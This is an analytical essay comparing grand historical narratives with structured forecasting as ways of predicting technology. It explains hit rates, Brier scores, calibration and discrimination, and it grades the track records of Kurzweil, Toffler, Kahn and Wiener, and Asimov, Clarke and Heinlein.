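# Grand historical narratives and structured forecasting as ways of predicting technology

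## What is being compared and how predictions are scored

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines will be able to do, when, and how they will affect people. Governments use these forecasts to plan research and regulation, and companies use them to decide what to build. Most other people encounter them in books, speeches and the news. Most forecasting methods belong to one of two families, grand historical narratives or structured forecasting.

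A grand historical narrative explains the past through one large pattern or force and predicts the future from it. Structured forecasting is any method that sets the question, the date and the way of judging the answer in advance. It includes surveys that collect experts' judgments by a fixed procedure, tournaments in which forecasters compete for accuracy, and models that extend a measured trend.

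### The same expectation in two forms

*Shaping the Fourth Industrial Revolution to Benefit All* (2016), the World Economic Forum's press release for a book by its founder, Klaus Schwab, presents the transformation of work by machines as one step in a historical sequence. In this account, earlier industrial revolutions freed humankind from animal power and brought mass production, and a new one has now begun, at exponential speed, that is "fundamentally changing the way we live, work and relate to one another". The claim about work is persuasive because of its place in this sequence. It gives no date or quantity, so it would be hard to describe a labour market in 2030 that would count as evidence against it.

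For *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) asked 339 experts from industry, universities and policy organisations about a version of the same expectation. The question, as worded on the prediction market page *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* on Manifold, was what percentage of US work hours in 2030 a future edition of a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, or a similar study chosen by an expert panel, would estimate as assisted by generative AI. The median expert answered 18%. The experts also gave a lower figure that they thought the true value had a 75% chance of matching or exceeding, and the median was 9%.

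It will be possible to check that forecast. Resolution, the step of deciding by criteria fixed beforehand whether a forecast event happened, needs a published measurement, and one already exists. The St. Louis Fed's FRED Blog describes a quarterly survey of workers aged 18 to 64, run by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, that produces a series for work hours assisted. Murphy and colleagues showed their panel a starting value of 2%, taken from an early version of the survey study, but a later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for the same date, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Because estimates of past values can double on revision, a fixed question reduces disagreement about the outcome but doesn't eliminate it.

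A drawback of precise questions is that each covers only part of a broad claim. "Transform work" could also mean that fewer people have jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey that ended in February 2026, economists expected that with very rapid AI progress, the share of US adults in the labour force would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 55% in 2050, with an 80% range of 45.5% to 61%. The Congressional Budget Office projects 62.2% for 2050. AI could easily assist a third of all working hours while just as many people work as before, in which case one question would show a dramatic change and the other would show none. Schwab's sentence fits either outcome, so it can't be scored, though it may still direct attention to something that neither question covers.

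### Why a hit rate is not enough

The simplest way to grade a forecaster is the hit rate, which is the share of their judgeable predictions that came true. (Meteorologists use the term for the share of actual events that a forecaster predicted.) The futurist Ray Kurzweil reports a hit rate for his own predictions, though the figure is disputed. A hit rate doesn't account for how confident the forecaster was or how hard the predictions were, and it means very little without that information.

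Suppose a forecaster makes twenty predictions and ten come true. Luke Muehlhauser points out in Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that whether this is a good result depends on how confident the forecaster was. If they gave each prediction a 90% chance, about eighteen should have come true, so ten is a poor result. If they gave each a 50% chance, ten is the expected number. Forecasters are well calibrated when their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

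The difficulty of the predictions matters just as much. If the twenty predictions were that a fair coin would land heads, ten hits would show no skill, and a forecaster who gave each a 50% probability would be perfectly calibrated but provide no useful information. If each predicted event had a base rate of one in fifty, meaning that it happened in one of every fifty comparable past cases, we would expect fewer than one hit in twenty on average by chance, and ten would be very unlikely.

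The percentage of forecasts that were right can badly mislead, as a set of tornado forecasts from 1884 shows. Sergeant John Finley forecast "tornado" or "no tornado" twice a day for eighteen regions of the United States and claimed to be more than 95% accurate. About 97% of the 2,803 forecasts on record were right, but a critic replied that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time. These figures come from the scoring guide of the WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather scientists.

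The critic had a point that the rule "never a tornado" gets a higher percentage right, but Finley's forecasts still showed some skill. Tornadoes struck on 51 of the 2,803 occasions, a base rate of under 2%. Finley forecast a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, about fifteen times the rate expected by chance. Finley also forecast a tornado on 55% of the occasions when one came and on fewer than 3% of the occasions when none did. The forecasts therefore showed discrimination, which means giving higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not. The rule "never a tornado" shows none, because it gives the same forecast every time.

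### The Brier score

What forecasters needed was a measure that takes in confidence as well as correctness. It came from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between the probability and the outcome and averaging over all the forecasts. For yes-or-no questions, in the form now usual:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

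Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and one who says 50% to everything scores 0.25.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on threats to humanity that included a question on when an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems did so in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters (people whose scores in earlier contests put them in roughly the top 2%) had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the subject experts 8.6%. Rounded to 2% and 9%, the two forecasts score as follows.

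| Probability given | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | (0.02 − 1)² = 0.96 | (0.02 − 0)² = 0.0004 |
| 9% | (0.09 − 1)² = 0.83 | (0.09 − 0)² = 0.0081 |

Both forecasts scored badly, though the 9% forecast did slightly better. Had no system reached gold, both would have scored very well, and the 2% forecast would have done better. On a single question, whoever gave the higher probability to what happened gets the better score, whether through luck or good judgment. The 2% forecaster can always reply that an event with a 2% chance should happen one time in fifty, and that this was that time.

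Testing that reply takes many questions. Suppose one person gives each of a hundred separate events a 2% chance and another gives each a 9% chance. If two of the events happen, the first person's average score is 0.020 and the second's is 0.025. If nine happen, the scores are 0.087 and 0.082, so the second person does better. The break-even rate is 5.5%, halfway between the two forecasts. The Olympiad result is some evidence for the experts, who had thought it about four times as likely as the superforecasters had, but one result is not enough to tell which group is more accurate in general. Over the 38 tournament questions that had resolved, the two groups were nearly equally accurate.

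Brier chose the square for a reason. He worried that a scoring system would tempt forecasters to play the system instead of saying what they believed. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability q but announces p. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes 70% but reports 100% should expect a score of 0.30, instead of the 0.21 expected from reporting 70%. Forecasters who give only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them are, in Brier's phrase, "fooling nobody but" themselves.

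Honest forecasting cannot reduce the other term, q(1 − q), which is 0.25 for a coin toss and about 0.02 for an event with a one-in-fifty chance. Scores from different sets of questions are therefore not comparable, and a forecaster of rare events can have a tiny Brier score without any skill. Published scores can also be on different scales. Brier's original formula counts the error on "yes" and the error on "no" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2, while the newer version runs from 0 to 1. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, calculates that someone who is 80% confident and right 80% of the time scores 0.32 on the original scale. The same person scores 0.16 on the newer one.

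### Calibration and discrimination in one number

The Brier score combines calibration (whether events happen as often as forecast) and discrimination (whether forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones), and a forecaster can have one without the other. For example, three weather forecasters work in a town where it rains on 30 days out of 100. Ana forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Ben studies the sky and says 10% on 60 of the days, and it rains on 6 of them. He says 60% on the other 40, and it rains on 24. Cleo sorts the days as Ben does, but says 30% where he says 10% and 90% where he says 60%.

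| Forecaster | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Cleo | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.21 |

The score equals the calibration error, minus the discrimination, plus a term for how variable the weather is (here 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). Calibration error is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the frequency that followed. Discrimination here is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group of days and the overall 30%. Ana and Cleo tie, although Ana knows nothing about any particular day and Cleo knows as much as Ben. Cleo's forecasts are also easier to correct, since a user who has seen the record can read every "90%" as 60%, while no comparable correction is possible for Ana's.

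Ana is in effect a baseline forecast, a mechanical rule that a forecaster should beat. Brier's own paper included one. Ten actual rain forecasts scored 0.095 on today's scale, while repeating the share of wet occasions in that period scored 0.21 and repeating an assumed long-run average of 20% scored 0.22. Other baselines assume that nothing changes or that the trend continues. For the question about work hours, that would mean holding the share at 4.1% until 2030 or extending a line through the quarterly survey results.

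Such rules are harder to beat than they look. In the 2022 tournament, individual superforecasters and experts did no better than predictions of "no change" or a simple extension of the trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to the questions, many of which concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Comparing only two groups of people can therefore hide the fact that simply extending the trend would have beaten both.

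### Why the old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser learned very little when he tried to find and grade forecasts from fifty years ago, though these tools should make that possible. He did the work for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far it could rely on forecasts of ten years or more.

The most common problem was ambiguous wording. Anyone with the statistics can score a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, or a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by the same year. But for a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, it is unclear whether a machine would qualify if it did well only on IQ tests, or if it beat people at chess. Another 1964 forecast was that a central data store would have "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. Given how the internet grew, this came true in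 different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people.

Even an exactly worded forecast can be hard to check, because the numbers needed may be missing. For a 1967 estimate of the US population aged 14 and over in 2000, the checkers found two sources that disagreed substantially, and one of them counted only people aged 15 and over. Unclear confidence was a worse problem. Most of the old forecasters did not say how confident they were, or used words like "likely", which different readers take to mean very different odds. Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the plan had a "fair chance". The man who wrote those words later said he had meant odds of three to one against success.

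The remaining obstacles come from how the exercises were designed. Hardly any recorded a baseline at the time, such as a poll of educated non-specialists, so nobody can now say how hard the questions were. Incentives were also weak, since as far as Muehlhauser could tell, no one connected with even the most prominent long-range studies later checked the forecasts. Few studies assigned methods at random, so it is unclear whether a better score came from the method or from the people who used it. A decision-maker may also learn little from a forecasting record that covers a different kind of question from their own.

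Grading forecasts after the fact adds its own errors. Muehlhauser commissioned a study of at least 400 old forecasts, and its assessor read every one as a claim about when something would first happen. One forecast from 1978 was that 55.2% of working-age Canadian women would be employed in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which most people would call close, but the assessor marked the forecast wrong because the rate had already reached 55% in 1985. Muehlhauser advised against drawing any major conclusion from the study.

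### What a fair comparison would need

Muehlhauser's ideal is a series of experiments that start now, apply several methods to a large and varied set of long-range questions, and wait for the outcomes. All forecasters would answer the same questions, or at least overlapping ones, because those who choose their own tend to choose questions they find easy. They would give probabilities on the same day, with the same information available. The organizers would record the baselines at the outset. The questions should also not all depend on one cause, because thirty questions settled by a single jump in AI ability are closer to one independent test than to thirty.

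Someone has to turn a grand narrative into specific questions before it can be scored. The narrator can disown questions written by a critic, and a narrator who writes them after the outcome is known will favor the narrative. The questions therefore have to be written beforehand, with the narrator's agreement. For ideas that are hard to word exactly, Muehlhauser describes forecasting the verdict of a named judge. One question on the forecasting site Metaculus was whether there would be "fairly convincing evidence" for a disputed form of nuclear energy by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide, with three physicists in reserve. Murphy and colleagues use a similar method for the broadest question, the overall pace of AI. They describe slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and ask which one the average panelist in 2030 will say the world is in. The forecast is then partly about the panelists'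 psychology, but a narrative about acceleration can at least be compared with other forecasts and do worse than them.

A ten-year forecast takes ten years to score, however the study is designed. Of the studies Muehlhauser found, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's project on expert political judgment came nearest to these standards, but it included almost no ten-year results when Tetlock published it in 2005.

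## Futurists who reason from one big trend

Most of the long-range predictions that are now old enough to check come from futurists, people who write and lecture about the future for a living. They seldom gave probabilities, so their records come down to hit rates, with all the weaknesses of that measure. Many of them also share a procedure. They choose a driving force, treat it as general, and derive predictions from it in fields as far apart as medicine, schooling and road transport. (Tetlock calls experts who apply one big idea to everything hedgehogs.)

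### The law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who built reading machines for the blind and commercial speech recognition systems, has followed this procedure more openly than most. His driving force comes from computing, where the amount of calculation a dollar buys had grown exponentially for decades, largely because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law. Kurzweil explained the growth as feedback in which better technology helps people build still better technology, so progress compounds at a rising rate. He called this the law of accelerating returns.

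Kurzweil then generalised the law, writing in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that it "applies to all of technology, indeed to any evolutionary process". He acknowledged that any single technology eventually levels off, but argued that a new one always arrives to continue the growth. *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong 2013) summarises his model as placing biological evolution, toolmaking, computers and future AI on one exponential curve. Kurzweil expects this curve to lead to the Singularity, a merger of human and machine intelligence, in about 2045.

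Most of the risk comes from that generalisation. Kurzweil had an index to plot and decades of data for computers, but nothing comparable for many of the other fields, so there he relied on the law in place of measurements. When specialists pointed to obstacles in their own subjects, he could also use the law to answer that acceleration would overcome them.

In a 2001 essay, "The Law of Accelerating Returns", Kurzweil used the law to forecast life expectancy. He wrote that it had risen by a few days every year in the eighteenth century and a couple of weeks every year in the nineteenth, and was now rising by "almost a half a year every year". He concluded that, with genomics and computer-aided drug design, the gain would exceed one year per year within ten years. From then on, a person's remaining life expectancy would no longer shrink with age.

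The last of the three figures was wrong. American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years per year at the time, the world average by about 0.3, and that of the longest-lived groups by only 0.1. But even Kurzweil's own numbers don't lead to 2011. Going from two weeks a year in about 1850 to half a year in 2001 is a thirteenfold rise, or 3.7 doublings in 150 years, which is one doubling about every 40 years. At that rate, life expectancy would start rising by a full year per year in about 2041. With the true American figure of 0.2, the doubling time is 63 years and the date is in the 2140s. To reach 2011, Kurzweil had to assume that the new biology would cut the doubling time from forty years to ten.

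He also paid little attention to where the earlier gains had come from. Much of the rise in life expectancy came from preventing early deaths, especially among children, and a country that has nearly eliminated those deaths cannot repeat the gain. A plot of life expectancy since 1950, which anyone could have drawn in 2001, is nearly a straight line that bends slightly downwards.

Kurzweil has changed his predicted date but not his method. In 2016 he expected the turning point by 2029. He now expects it around 2032, according to *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (Gefen, 2026), because AI can screen millions of molecules and simulate biological processes. Most work on ageing is still limited to cell studies, animal trials or preliminary human research. The predicted date slipped by 18 years between 2001 and 2016 but by only three in the decade since, so it is getting closer. The first version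 of the prediction failed outright, yet Kurzweil still makes the same general argument. He told Fortune, in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), that human thinking "will expand exponentially" through machines.

### One record, many scores

Kurzweil deserves credit for writing down predictions with dates, which few futurists do. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) describes life in 2009 and 2019 in detail. Several people have since graded these or his other predictions, with very different results.

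| Grader | Predictions | Judged right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, later count | 147 from several works | 86% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| A second group of volunteers | The same 172 | 30% |
| Volunteers in a 2020 follow-up | 105 for 2019 | About 24% |
| A strict reading of Wikipedia's list | 59 for dates up to 2019 | 7% |

Kurzweil's first count includes 89 predictions he called entirely correct and 13 he called "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a few years. The 86% figure also combines 115 hits with 12 near misses. Armstrong, a researcher dissatisfied with the ratings he found online, had nine people grade the predictions on a five-point scale from "true" to "false"; the table combines "true" and "weakly true". They judged 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited from Youtopia,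 a site where volunteers earned points for good works, judged 57% false or weakly false. For the 2019 predictions, more than half the ratings were "false", not counting "weakly false".

Part of the spread comes from differences over what counts as one prediction. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of Armstrong's volunteers marked the first half false and the second half true. The sentence scores 50% if split this way and zero if read as a single claim. In the half that came true, Kurzweil predicted only that most local roads would stay as they were. One reader who required every part of a prediction to be true gave Kurzweil 10–20%, whereas Armstrong had given him over 50%.

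Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower a forecaster's score. If three statements depend on a fourth that turns out false, a grader who counts sentences will record four misses, though Kurzweil could fairly argue that he made only one mistake.

Vague wording leaves even more room for interpretation. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009, and he later insisted that they were. John Rennie's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, an IEEE Spectrum article that examines these defences, cites a market survey forecasting that such chips would reach only about a quarter of the memory market, and 6% of the market for other chips, by 2015. Kurzweil also counted his prediction of displays built into eyeglasses as a success because some existed, noting that he had never said they would be common. A grader who asks whether a technology exists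 anywhere will reach a very different total from one who asks whether ordinary people use it.

The 7% score is low because the grading was strict on both points. It uses the Wikipedia list that Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, linked to when he publicised the 86%. Four of the list's 59 gradable predictions came true as written. A prediction that people would use computers "the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books" fails on this reading, because only the book-sized ones were in normal use. The list leaves out a failed prediction from 1999, that life expectancy would exceed 100 by 2019, but also a correct one from 1990, that a computer would beat the world's best chess player by 2000, which happened in 1997.

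The share of predictions that count as true also depends on how the ratings are combined. The 2020 follow-up collected 3,078 separate ratings, and about 12% of them were "true". Averaging the ratings for each prediction instead leaves only three of the 105 predictions (3%) closest to "true". But averaging pulls every contested prediction towards the middle, so it also leaves only 32 (30%) close to "false".

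These totals don't account for how hard each prediction was. The 2020 volunteers gave their highest accuracy rating to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue. Second was a much better prediction, that people would protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did. Raters unanimously rejected five items, all about lifelike virtual reality or projected images. The hits on the strict list include two that accelerating returns don't explain. The economy kept growing without a global collapse, and cochlear implants came into wide use as their numbers kept rising at the old pace.

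Admirers also praise Kurzweil for foreseeing, in 1990, that people would use portable computers to reach networks of libraries and services. But according to IEEE Spectrum, by 1987 the French were already using almost three million terminals on the state's Minitel network to look up phone numbers, buy tickets and chat with strangers. Armstrong called even a 30% hit rate much better than chance. Several readers asked what hit rate chance would produce, but nobody could say because nobody had asked other people the same questions in 1999.

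No outside grader in the table scores Kurzweil above half, and his twenty-year predictions did much worse than his ten-year ones. Some of his defenders think he was right but early, since several of his predictions for 2009 about speech and translation came true by about 2019. They may be right, but those advances still took about twice as long as he predicted, and his law is supposed to predict timing.

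### His AI predictions now

Kurzweil's best-known prediction, which has not yet come due, is that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, judges converse by text and try to tell a computer from people. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* explains why he expects this. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year and databases of brain scans were doubling about as fast, so models of the brain would follow. He concluded that by the end of the 2020s there would be both the hardware and the software to match human intelligence.

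Kurzweil has a $20,000 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, with the proceeds going to charity. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) explains the rules, which are much stricter than the casual chats that people often call Turing tests. According to the text quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges each interview four candidates, one computer and three humans, for two hours apiece, which makes 24 hours of interviews.

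In 2010, neuroscientists and AI researchers objected that nobody had more than the faintest idea how to get there. Kurzweil's date looks far more plausible now. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), more than 500 forecasters have collectively put the chance of a pass at 85%. For a related test with informed, adversarial judges, the median forecast was April 2029. Kurzweil still predicts about 2029, as the Hungarian site itmania.hu reported in *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint* (2026).

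If the date holds, it will be a striking success, made decades ahead and against much expert opinion. It won't confirm the whole argument, though, because today's language models learned mainly from text, and their makers never had to reverse engineer a brain. Those models did need cheap computation, so the trend in computing would explain part of the success, but the route through brain scanning would explain hardly any of it. The economist John Quiggin remains unconvinced about the larger claim. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) republished a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book under the line "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away".

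One of Armstrong's readers noticed that Kurzweil had overestimated change in hardware and biology but had done much better on software. For example, he predicted that by 2019 carbon nanotubes would have replaced silicon, which still hasn't happened, and that neural networks would be widely used, which was correct. A single law of acceleration gives no reason to expect this difference between fields.

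### Other people's big trends

Alvin Toffler made a similar argument a generation earlier. *Future Shock* (1970) rests on the idea that "technology feeds on itself", which Toffler supported with a series of steep curves. One showed the speed of travel rising from 100 miles per hour in the 1880s to 400 in 1938, 800 by 1958 and 18,000 in orbit. Ordinary passengers today fly no faster than they did when the book came out, and Toffler often chose trends that were about to stop. He also expected people to colonise the ocean well before 2000, and flexible project teams to replace bureaucracies by 2020 at the latest. Most of the book is too vague to score.

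The physicist Michio Kaku thought better sources would solve the problem. For *Visions* (1997), he interviewed more than 150 scientists, and he dismissed Kurzweil's predictions as "preposterous". Yet he too assumed chips would keep improving at their historical pace, and he gave great weight to anything he regarded as a quantum technology. On that basis, he expected the microprocessor to be obsolete by 2020. On a strict reading, about 3% of the predictions in the first half or so of the book came true. Interviewing experts evidently doesn't help much if the author then interprets what they say through one favourite idea.

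For *Megatrends* (1982), John Naisbitt measured how much space newspapers gave to each subject. He reasoned that because a newspaper has a fixed amount of room, a subject that gains space must be displacing something that people now care about less. His general picture, including the shift from an industrial to an information society, holds up better than most. But he made almost no predictions specific enough to grade as right or wrong, so it is hard to tell how much of his success came from foresight and how much from broad wording.

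Pessimists have reasoned the same way. The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by announcing that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s because population growth had outrun the food supply. When famine on that scale did not come, Ehrlich changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

The economist Julian Simon believed the opposite, that human ingenuity makes resources cheaper in the long run, and in 1980 he and Ehrlich bet on it. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the basket cost more in 1990, after inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, Ehrlich's side would. All five prices fell in real terms, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

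The bet was a proper structured forecast, but it produced only one result from a noisy process. Economists later reran it over the ten-year windows since 1900 and found that Ehrlich's side would have won more than half of them. Those windows overlap and metal prices tend to move together, so the reruns amount to far fewer than a hundred independent tests, but they show that the result depended heavily on the starting year. Metal prices were also a weak proxy for what either man believed about the human future, and a win for Ehrlich would not have meant that the famines he predicted were any closer.

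### People who knew their field

Some people outside the futurist profession have done better. In 2004 the programmer Steve Yegge published nine gradable predictions about computing, mostly for the next five to ten years. About half came true as written, and seven or eight were at least roughly right. Internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s seem more accurate still. In them, Nathan Myhrvold and Bill Gates foresaw that the web browser would become a platform and could matter more than the operating system Microsoft made its money from. They could question engineers and study sales data, and they reasoned about specific protocols and competitors. They also examined their own past misjudgments, which futurists rarely do.

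This is weaker evidence than it looks. These people weren't chosen at random; they come to mind because they turned out to be right. The memos contain too few dates to calculate a hit rate comparable to Kurzweil's, and predicting five years ahead is much easier than predicting twenty. Steve Ballmer, Gates's successor at Microsoft, also had inside knowledge, but he wrongly said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win a significant market share.

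The economist Bryan Caplan has an even better record, having won all 23 of his public bets, which again shows how little a hit rate can mean. Caplan mostly waits for someone to say something extreme and bets against it. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before January 1, 2020, and won by a month. Betting this way exposes overconfidence well, but it will hardly ever give early warning of a large change.

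### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

*The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, was one of the most respected works of professional futurism. Kahn had made his name as a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, and the book drew on five years of work at the Hudson Institute, which he co-founded. Kahn and Wiener saw Western history as a "common, complex trend of interacting elements", divided it into thirteen strands, and expected these to continue for at least another 33 years. They also listed one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by 2000.

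Richard Albright had that list graded in 2002, according to Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”*. Eight experts rated each item from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What were they thinking?"), with 2 for a good prediction that had come true and 3 for one that still might. An item passed if its average was 2 or lower, and about 45% did. This rule is fairly demanding, since an item fails if six experts give it a 2 and the other two give it a 3.

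The best-rated items were cheap worldwide communication, computers throughout business, satellite broadcasts to the home, and lasers. The worst-rated included human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based defence against missiles. In Albright's breakdown by field, about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field.

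Whether 45% is a good result depends on how sure the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener said only that they would "probably agree" with 90–95% of the estimates on their list, which is ambiguous, so Muehlhauser inferred their confidence from their next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. On those they offered even money "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. The first hundred were supposed to be likelier than these, so each must have had a probability above 83%. A forecaster who gives 90% to each of a hundred events, of which 45 happen, gets a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 for giving each event 50%. Muehlhauser calls this huge overconfidence. They do seem to me to have been overconfident, but their wording is too loose to show exactly how much.

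### Three science fiction writers

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wanted a sample of people who were not famous for having been right. He chose the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, and commissioned the research firm Arb Research to grade their predictions (Karnofsky 2022, *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*). Arb excluded their fiction and searched 475 files of essays, books and interviews, about a third of their nonfiction. Most of the predictions had no target date, so Arb gave them the average forecast range of the same author's dated predictions.

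The graders also rated how difficult each prediction was when it was made, on a scale of 1 to 5. A 1 was already generally known, a 2 was the expert consensus, a 3 was speculative but on trend, a 4 was above trend or unusually detailed, and a 5 was prescient, with no trend to go on. The table covers predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead. "Difficult" means a 4 or 5, and the last column covers difficult predictions about technology with a definite date.

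| Author | All | Technology only | Difficult | Difficult, technology, dated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) | 6 of 11 (55%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) | 0 of 1 (0%) |

In 1964 Asimov predicted that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, though a manned expedition would be in preparation. He predicted that people would read documents on their phone screens. He also expected ground vehicles to hover a foot or two above the road. Clarke foresaw that satellites would let someone do business from Bali as easily as from London, but he also expected robot explorers all over Mars by 1983. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were that things that are probably impossible, such as time travel, would not happen. He predicted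 in one place that medicine would conquer the common cold and in another that doctors would still be looking for a cure.

Karnofsky concludes that the three did about as well as one would expect of thoughtful people making a casual effort. He sees the same pattern in Kahn and Wiener, and rates Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine". He thinks people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right, and look foolish mainly because they state them too confidently.

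Karnofsky uses this result to defend his belief that advanced AI could make this the most important century in human history against the common objection that nobody can foresee anything so far ahead. He replies that if casual guesses did fairly well, forecasts based on surveys of researchers and thousands of hours of analysis should be taken seriously. Suppose a reader thinks today's AI forecasts are equally likely to be as good as Asimov's difficult predictions (48%) or as bad as Heinlein's (6%). The average is 27%, and a 27% chance of something that important would justify attention.

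The grading behind these percentages is less reliable than the arithmetic. The percentages leave out every item that Arb marked as ambiguous or a near miss. If those items counted as failures, Asimov would fall from 44% to 35%, Clarke from 47% to 40%, and Heinlein from 32% to 28%. Asimov's score in the last column would fall from five of six to five of ten. Near misses should count as failures, but truly ambiguous items should probably be left out, so the fair figures lie between the two. A strict grader would also reject some of the hits. Arb gave credit for a statement that computers "may well" foster creativity, which no outcome could have refuted, and for a remark that pollution would become more apparent.

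When Karnofsky posted the results on the forum LessWrong, readers disputed individual grades, and Arb paid for corrections. For example, Heinlein had predicted that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic "brain" would control all aircraft. Arb had marked this correct, apparently because autopilots exist. After a reader objected, the data collector changed the grade to "ambiguous", though the reader thought the prediction was clearly wrong. The two never agreed on Heinlein's line that interplanetary travel was "waiting at your front door — C.O.D." The collector thought it promised cheap commercial flights, while the reader thought it meant that the technology would be there once somebody paid for it.

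Other readers questioned the comparison. Writers whose guesses had aged badly might never have joined the Big Three, so the sample may favour good forecasters. One reader doubted that professional reports are more accurate than Asimov, because their authors also want to look respectable. The data collector answered that science fiction writers had an even stronger motive to entertain.

I think a more serious objection is that added rigour helps only if it extends to the assumptions that matter. In one model behind the forecasts Karnofsky relies on, the chance of transformative AI runs from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computation becomes after 2025, a figure that calibration training does not provide. Karnofsky has shown that long-range prediction isn't hopeless, but we can't tell from three writers' record on phones and Mars probes how far to trust a particular forecast about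 AI.

### The futurists' reply

Many futurists say that grading forecasts for accuracy misses the point. Kahn listed the aims of his method as stretching the imagination, clarifying issues and helping people to recognise new patterns. He did not list accurate prediction. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), Andy Hines, a consultant who also taught futures studies at the University of Houston, argues that a good forecast is one that "stimulates your thinking and leads to subsequent action", so a forecast that nobody uses does no good even if it is correct.

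Hines admits that clients still ask about accuracy, so in 2009 he graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that he and two colleagues had published in the 1990s. He gave them an average of 4.05 on a five-point scale, while more than a dozen fellow futurists gave them 3.42. He rated 66% "on track" and compared this with a colleague's finding that 23 of 34 forecasts from 1967 had come true. But his "on track" ratings were themselves forecasts, because 2025 was still 16 years away. He gave that rating to a forecast that ships would harvest Antarctic icebergs to water Saudi Arabia and the Australian outback, which had not happened by the end of 2025. He also gave it to a forecast that AI would aid professionals and take over routine tasks, which clearly has happened. Hines noticed that he had overestimated genetics and often underestimated information technology, much the same divide that Albright found.

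The defence has some merit. A company that had prepared for several possible futures might well cope better with the one that arrived, even if none of the scenarios matched it. But that is also a claim about results, and checking it would require comparing the decisions of clients who had such help with those of similar firms that did not, which Hines does not do. The defence also does not suit futurists who advertise their hit rates, least of all Kurzweil, who says in his talks that he began to study rates of change because technology businesses so often fail by getting the timing wrong. As IEEE Spectrum observed, anyone who had launched a product in the 1990s that depended on self-driving cars or instant speech translation would have been in trouble.

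## Historians and theories of history

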